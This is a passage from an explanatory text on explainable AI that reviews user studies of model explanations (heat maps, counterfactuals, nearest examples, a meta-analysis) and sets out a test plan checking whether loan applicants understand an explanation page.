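For feature attribution, accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 67.6% with the note to 79.2% with the scope statement and 80.4% with the full system, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time. The paper's overall accuracies, 49.3% for the note and 76.0% for the full system, are less reliable, because averaging the accuracies above over four answerable and six unanswerable questions gives about 44% and 72%. The full system did much better on either calculation.

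Participants also found the full system more useful than the scope statement alone. For feature attribution, the scope statement alone made the explanation seem less detailed than the note did, probably because it drew attention to what was missing. Adding the second explanation to the scope statement removed this disadvantage.

The study has several limitations. No online group received the second explanation without a scope statement, so the experiment cannot show how much it would have achieved alone. The interviews suggest that it would not have been enough, but they had no comparison group. People with a chatbot spent about 16 minutes on the study instead of 10, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time and practice. The chatbot's description of each explanation's limits included misreadings from the interviews, and the test covered much the same ones, so people may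 have learned those particular limits rather than general caution. Even with the full system, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The online test did not include counterfactuals, and everyone took it immediately after using the system.

The results suggest that lenders should correct a misreading when it occurs. Suppose an applicant reads that lender B would have approved the loan with less debt and no missed payment, and asks which of the two counted more. The reply could be: "This page shows what would have to change, not how much each fact counted. In your case, either fact was enough for a refusal." The second sentence comes from the stored outputs for the other combinations of debt and missed payments. A lender without a chatbot could print a few likely questions and replies beside each explanation. The study did not test printed replies, but it found that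 a brief, general description of an explanation left most people unaware of what the explanation could not answer.

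## Testing whether each audience understood

People who misread an explanation rarely notice, so asking them whether they understood it is a poor test. It is better to give them a task that the explanation should have made possible. The right task depends on why they need the explanation:

| Reader | Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who wants to understand the model | Predict the model's output for new inputs (forward simulation) | More correct predictions than guessing would produce |
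| Developer | Find a fault that a colleague has planted | Finding the fault without raising false alarms about sound models |
| Professional user | Decide whether to follow each output when some are wrong | Accepting the right outputs and rejecting the wrong ones |
| Person affected | Choose what to do next | A step that would lead to the result they want |

Success at one task does not guarantee success at another. A loan officer may be able to predict every refusal by lender B's network and still follow its decision when the applicant's recorded income is wrong.

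### Predicting a model's output from heat maps

Forward simulation is only informative if people can't guess the model's answer without the explanation. Most people shown a photograph of a dog will predict that the model will answer "dog", whatever the heat map highlights. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using abstract curves.

The researchers made each curve by adding either a peak or a valley to a random zigzag, covering 15% of its length. A simulated AI labelled the curve A if the added shape was a peak and B if it was a valley. The zigzag had its own peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people needed a heat map to find the added one. The map showed them where it was, but they had to work out for themselves that the label depended on whether it was a peak or a valley.

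The researchers randomly assigned 200 people to four groups. For the first group, the highlighted region matched the position of the added shape, apart from some noise that made the map look realistic. For the other three, they shifted the region sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the shape. Participants predicted the labels of 20 curves and saw the right answer after each one, then predicted another 20 without feedback. They also described the pattern they thought the AI used.

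| Correctness of the heat map | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) | People who described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People with maps that were 70% or 55% correct did significantly worse than those with fully correct maps. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the data were compatible with effects from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 2. It is therefore unclear whether raising a method's faithfulness score from 85% to 100% would help readers understand more.

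People were hardly less accurate with the 55% maps than with the 70% maps. Baer and colleagues suggest a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But accuracy with the 70% maps was already close to chance, so it had little room to fall.

There was also a split between participants that the averages don't show. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right, which would happen less than 1% of the time by guessing. Many of the other 28 did little better than chance. With the 70% and 55% maps, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the maps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to use them, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

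It is unclear why fully correct maps did not help more people. Some may not have understood what a heat map was for, since 23 participants across the four groups described only the highlighting and not the curve. Participants who could predict the output also could not always describe the rule. Of the 23 who saw fully correct maps and predicted successfully, 12 described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two described none. Some of them may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, so it makes sense to ask people both to predict the output and to describe the pattern.

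The experiment had no group without a heat map, so it cannot show whether the poorer maps misled people or just didn't help them. It also used a simulated AI that followed one simple rule, and real attribution methods make errors other than a sideways shift.

### Why satisfaction ratings are not enough

Baer and colleagues also asked participants to rate the explanations. With fully correct maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70% and 55% maps, 40% and 37% agreed, although these groups could barely predict the AI's output.

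Across the four groups, the five ratings correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with accuracy (0.24 at most). Someone who found the explanation helpful also tended to find it complete and detailed, whether or not they could use it. The ratings correlated somewhat better with accuracy when the maps were fully correct, but mainly among people who already predicted well. Developers seldom know whether a real explanation is fully correct, which makes the ratings hard to rely on.

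Ratings can also understate how much an explanation helped. In the admissions experiment by Cheng and colleagues, a bar chart helped people answer more questions correctly without making them feel that they understood more. Ratings are still useful for finding out whether people are frustrated or would read the explanation at all.

### Questions that the explanation cannot answer

A test that covers only what an explanation states will miss any unsupported conclusions people draw from it. Some questions should therefore have "cannot tell from this explanation" as the right answer.

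Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, included such questions in a study of 200 people in the UK, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The study used two simple models that predicted a person's risk of disease, so the explanations could be completely accurate. Each participant saw four explanations of one of these models:

- a bar chart of how important each feature was to the model overall
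- a decision surface, which is a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary
- a counterfactual, such as a statement that a glucose level of 150 and a BMI of 30 would have led to a prediction of low risk
- the model itself, as a formula or a decision tree

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about information given in the explanation, and the second went beyond it. For the counterfactual, the second statement was that BMI and glucose influenced the person's result most.

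| Explanation | Correct answers about information it gave |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Feature importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

People did much worse on the second kind of statement. Counterfactuals gave the best result, with 39% recognising that they could not tell, but guessing among three options would give 33%. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" about 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was the right answer to four of them.

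Participants rated the decision surface and the bar chart as the easiest to understand. They answered questions about the information in these two explanations well, but were poor at recognising the explanations' limits. Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. The evidence for a general rule is fairly weak, because the study compared only four explanations. Participants were also not significantly worse at recognising the limits of the two easy ones than those of the model itself, which they found hardest to understand. The study does show that an explanation can be accurate and easy to read and still leave most readers unaware of its limits.

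For feature importance and the model itself, people who wrongly judged the second statement true or false were significantly more confident than those who recognised that they could not tell, so confidence did not help identify who had answered wrongly.

Writing these questions takes care. For the formula, one statement was that increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would decrease their predicted risk, and the right answer was "cannot infer". The formula contains everything needed to calculate a prediction, so this is probably the right answer because the two features have opposite effects and the statement doesn't give the size of either change. A question like this tests how carefully people read the statement more than whether they know the limits of the explanation.

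A test should also mix unanswerable questions with answerable ones, as the later test of the Explanation Navigator did. Otherwise people could get full marks by always choosing "cannot tell".

### Whether professionals follow the right outputs

For a professional user, the usual measure is how many decisions are correct with the model's help. This can hide a harmful change in behaviour. Suppose doctors make a yes-or-no diagnosis from 100 scans with a model that is right about 80 of them:

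| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct diagnoses (of 100) | 82 | 82 |

The explanations leave the total unchanged, but the doctors follow 16 wrong outputs instead of 10. A test should therefore report the two rates separately and include enough wrong outputs to measure the second. Some of these should share a cause, because a model that relies on a shortcut will repeat the same mistake. If the doctors record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, the researchers can also tell whether the output changed the doctors' minds.

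A series of experiments on mushroom picking in Austria measured this kind of decision. Participants used an imaginary app, Forestly, which listed the likely species for a photograph, their probabilities and whether they were edible. The app used a real model that made mistakes. Participants had to decide whether to pick the mushroom.

JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes an online experiment with 410 people that tested a general introduction to how the AI worked and explanations of each output. The introduction had no significant effect, but the explanations led to more correct decisions. A second experiment, with 328 visitors to an art festival, repeated this result but not some of the earlier findings about people's trust in the app.

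Those explanations combined a Grad-CAM heat map with the most similar image known to the model for each likely species. Most of the festival visitors who talked to the researchers about the explanations had mainly looked at the similar images. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, therefore tested the parts separately. They divided 501 people into four groups:

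- One group saw no explanation.
- One saw the Grad-CAM heat map.
- One saw the nearest examples, meaning the most similar image for each likely species.
- One saw unit concepts. The researchers had labelled the units that mattered most to the output, and the app showed each label with a map of where the unit was active.

In general, the nearest examples improved decisions most. The effects varied between mushrooms, and explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to trust a correct output or doubt a wrong one. For example, a heat map that highlights only the background gives people a good reason to doubt the output.

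Humer and colleagues conclude that heat maps may be less useful to ordinary users than researchers expect. The result does not show that the nearest examples helped people understand the model better. People could have used the photographs of likely species as a field guide, comparing the mushrooms themselves and ignoring how the model reached its answer. That would help a mushroom picker, but not someone who has to judge whether the model is sound.

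The benefit of explanations looks smaller when many experiments are combined. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, analysed 33 studies from 27 articles. The results are standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between two groups by the typical spread of people's scores:

| Comparison | Effect on correct decisions | 95% interval |
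|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's scores typically varied by 15 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of about 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from the AI's predictions and little from the explanations. Studies with a high risk of bias reported a larger gain from explanations (0.28), so even 0.09 may be too high.

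The type of explanation made no significant difference. Compared with AI alone, the effect was 0.11 for feature attribution, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. This is compatible with the mushroom result, because similar images suit a task of comparing pictures and may help less in other tasks. Haag also suggests that an explanation must fit the task, but the analysis did not measure this fit.

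The analysis covers only the accuracy of people's decisions, so it cannot show whether explanations made them follow more wrong outputs, as in the example with the doctors. It also leaves out forward simulation, so a small effect does not mean people learned nothing about the model.

Wrong explanations can keep affecting people after they stop using the model. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* describes an experiment where people identified architectural styles with the help of an AI. Incorrect explanations made them less accurate both when they worked with the AI and when they later worked alone. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) calls this harm a misinformation effect. A hospital that tests explanations on trainee doctors should therefore test the doctors again without the model.

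A test for loan officers at the two lenders could use invented applications with payslips attached. Some payslips would confirm the recorded income. Others would show €34,300 instead of the recorded €30,000, so the officer should overturn lender A's refusal but uphold lender B's. The correct answers cannot be based on whether applicants repaid, because neither lender has repayment records for applicants like this one.

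### A test plan for the applicant's page

The following plan tests whether applicants can use the lenders' first page, the summary that repeats the refusal letter. It needs 360 people, whom the researchers assign at random to six groups of 60. Three groups see lender A's decision and three see lender B's:

- The comparison group sees a notice that lists only the missed payment and the high debt.
- The summary group sees the full summary.
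- The form group sees the summary and the what-if form.

The participants should not work for the lender, and they should have varied levels of education. Xuan and colleagues found that people with more education did better on both kinds of question, so testing only graduates would probably make the page look clearer than it is. Everyone keeps the page open while answering, as a real applicant could. A short pilot with about ten other people can reveal badly worded questions.

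Participants read about the applicant who earns €30,000, owes €12,000 and missed a payment on 10 March 2026, then answer ten questions. For the first six, they should assume that the applicant's income and the lender's rules stay the same and that the applicant misses no more payments.

| Question | Right answer for lender A | Right answer for lender B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The applicant pays off €2,000 and reapplies in November 2026. Will the lender approve the loan? | Yes | No |
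| 2. The applicant pays off €1,000 and reapplies in November 2026. Will the lender approve it? | No | No |
| 3. The applicant reapplies in April 2027 and still owes €12,000. Will the lender approve it? | Yes | No |
| 4. The applicant reapplies in April 2027 and owes €10,000. Will the lender approve it? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. The applicant has €2,000 to spare and wants the loan as soon as possible. What should they do? | Pay off debt and reapply now | Pay off debt and reapply after 10 March 2027 |
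| 6. The applicant can prove that the missed payment is a mistake. What is the cheapest way to get the loan now? | Send the proof | Send the proof and pay off €1,500 |
| 7. Would another lender refuse the loan too? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 8. Would this applicant fail to repay the loan? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
| 9. Does the program make the right decision about most applicants? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |
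| 10. Will the lender still use this rule in April 2027? | Cannot tell | Cannot tell |

Questions 1 to 4 test forward simulation, 5 and 6 test the next step, and 7 to 10 test whether people recognise the limits of the page. Every question includes "Cannot tell" as an option. Four of the first six questions have different answers for the two lenders, so people cannot do well on both pages by relying on common sense. Someone who assumes that paying off debt always helps will get question 1 right for lender A and wrong for lender B.

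To pass, a participant must answer both next-step questions correctly, as well as at least three of questions 1 to 4 and at least three of questions 7 to 10. Someone who always chose "cannot tell" would fail. Most questions have three options and the next-step questions have four, so fewer than one in 1,000 people guessing at random would pass.

No research settles what share of readers should pass, and the right share depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Here, an applicant could lose €2,000 and several months because of a mistake. A reasonable aim is for at least 80% of applicants to understand the page. If exactly 80% of a group passed (48 of 60 people), the true share could be as low as 68%. The page should count as successful only if at least 54 pass, because the 95% interval for the true share is then about 80% to 95%. The first version may well fail this demanding standard.

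The comparison group does not have to reach this mark. It shows how often people answer correctly without seeing the rule. The form group may look up the answers to the first four questions in the form, so its results show whether people can find the answers, not whether they have learned the rule.

The lender should look at which questions people got wrong before it rewrites the page:

| Pattern of answers | Likely problem | What to change |
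|---|---|---|
| Lender B's readers miss questions 1 and 5, but lender A's do not | They think that paying off the debt is enough | Put the warning about the missed payment directly after the decision |
| Readers at both lenders miss question 2 | They know the debt must fall but not how far | Show the €10,500 limit beside the current debt of €12,000 |
| Readers get questions 1 to 4 right but 5 or 6 wrong | They understand the rule but cannot turn it into a plan | List the possible steps with amounts and dates |
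| Readers get the first six right but miss 7 to 10 | They read more into the page than it contains | Print these questions on the page with short replies |
| Readers choose "cannot tell" for most questions | The page is too vague or too difficult | Shorten it and state the rule earlier |
| The form group does no better than the summary group | People do not use the form, or the summary is already enough | Check how many people opened the form, then simplify it or leave it out |
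| The comparison group does as well as the others on the first six | People can guess the answers | Write harder questions before drawing any conclusion about the page |

After changing the page, the lender should repeat the test with new participants, because the first group has already seen the questions.
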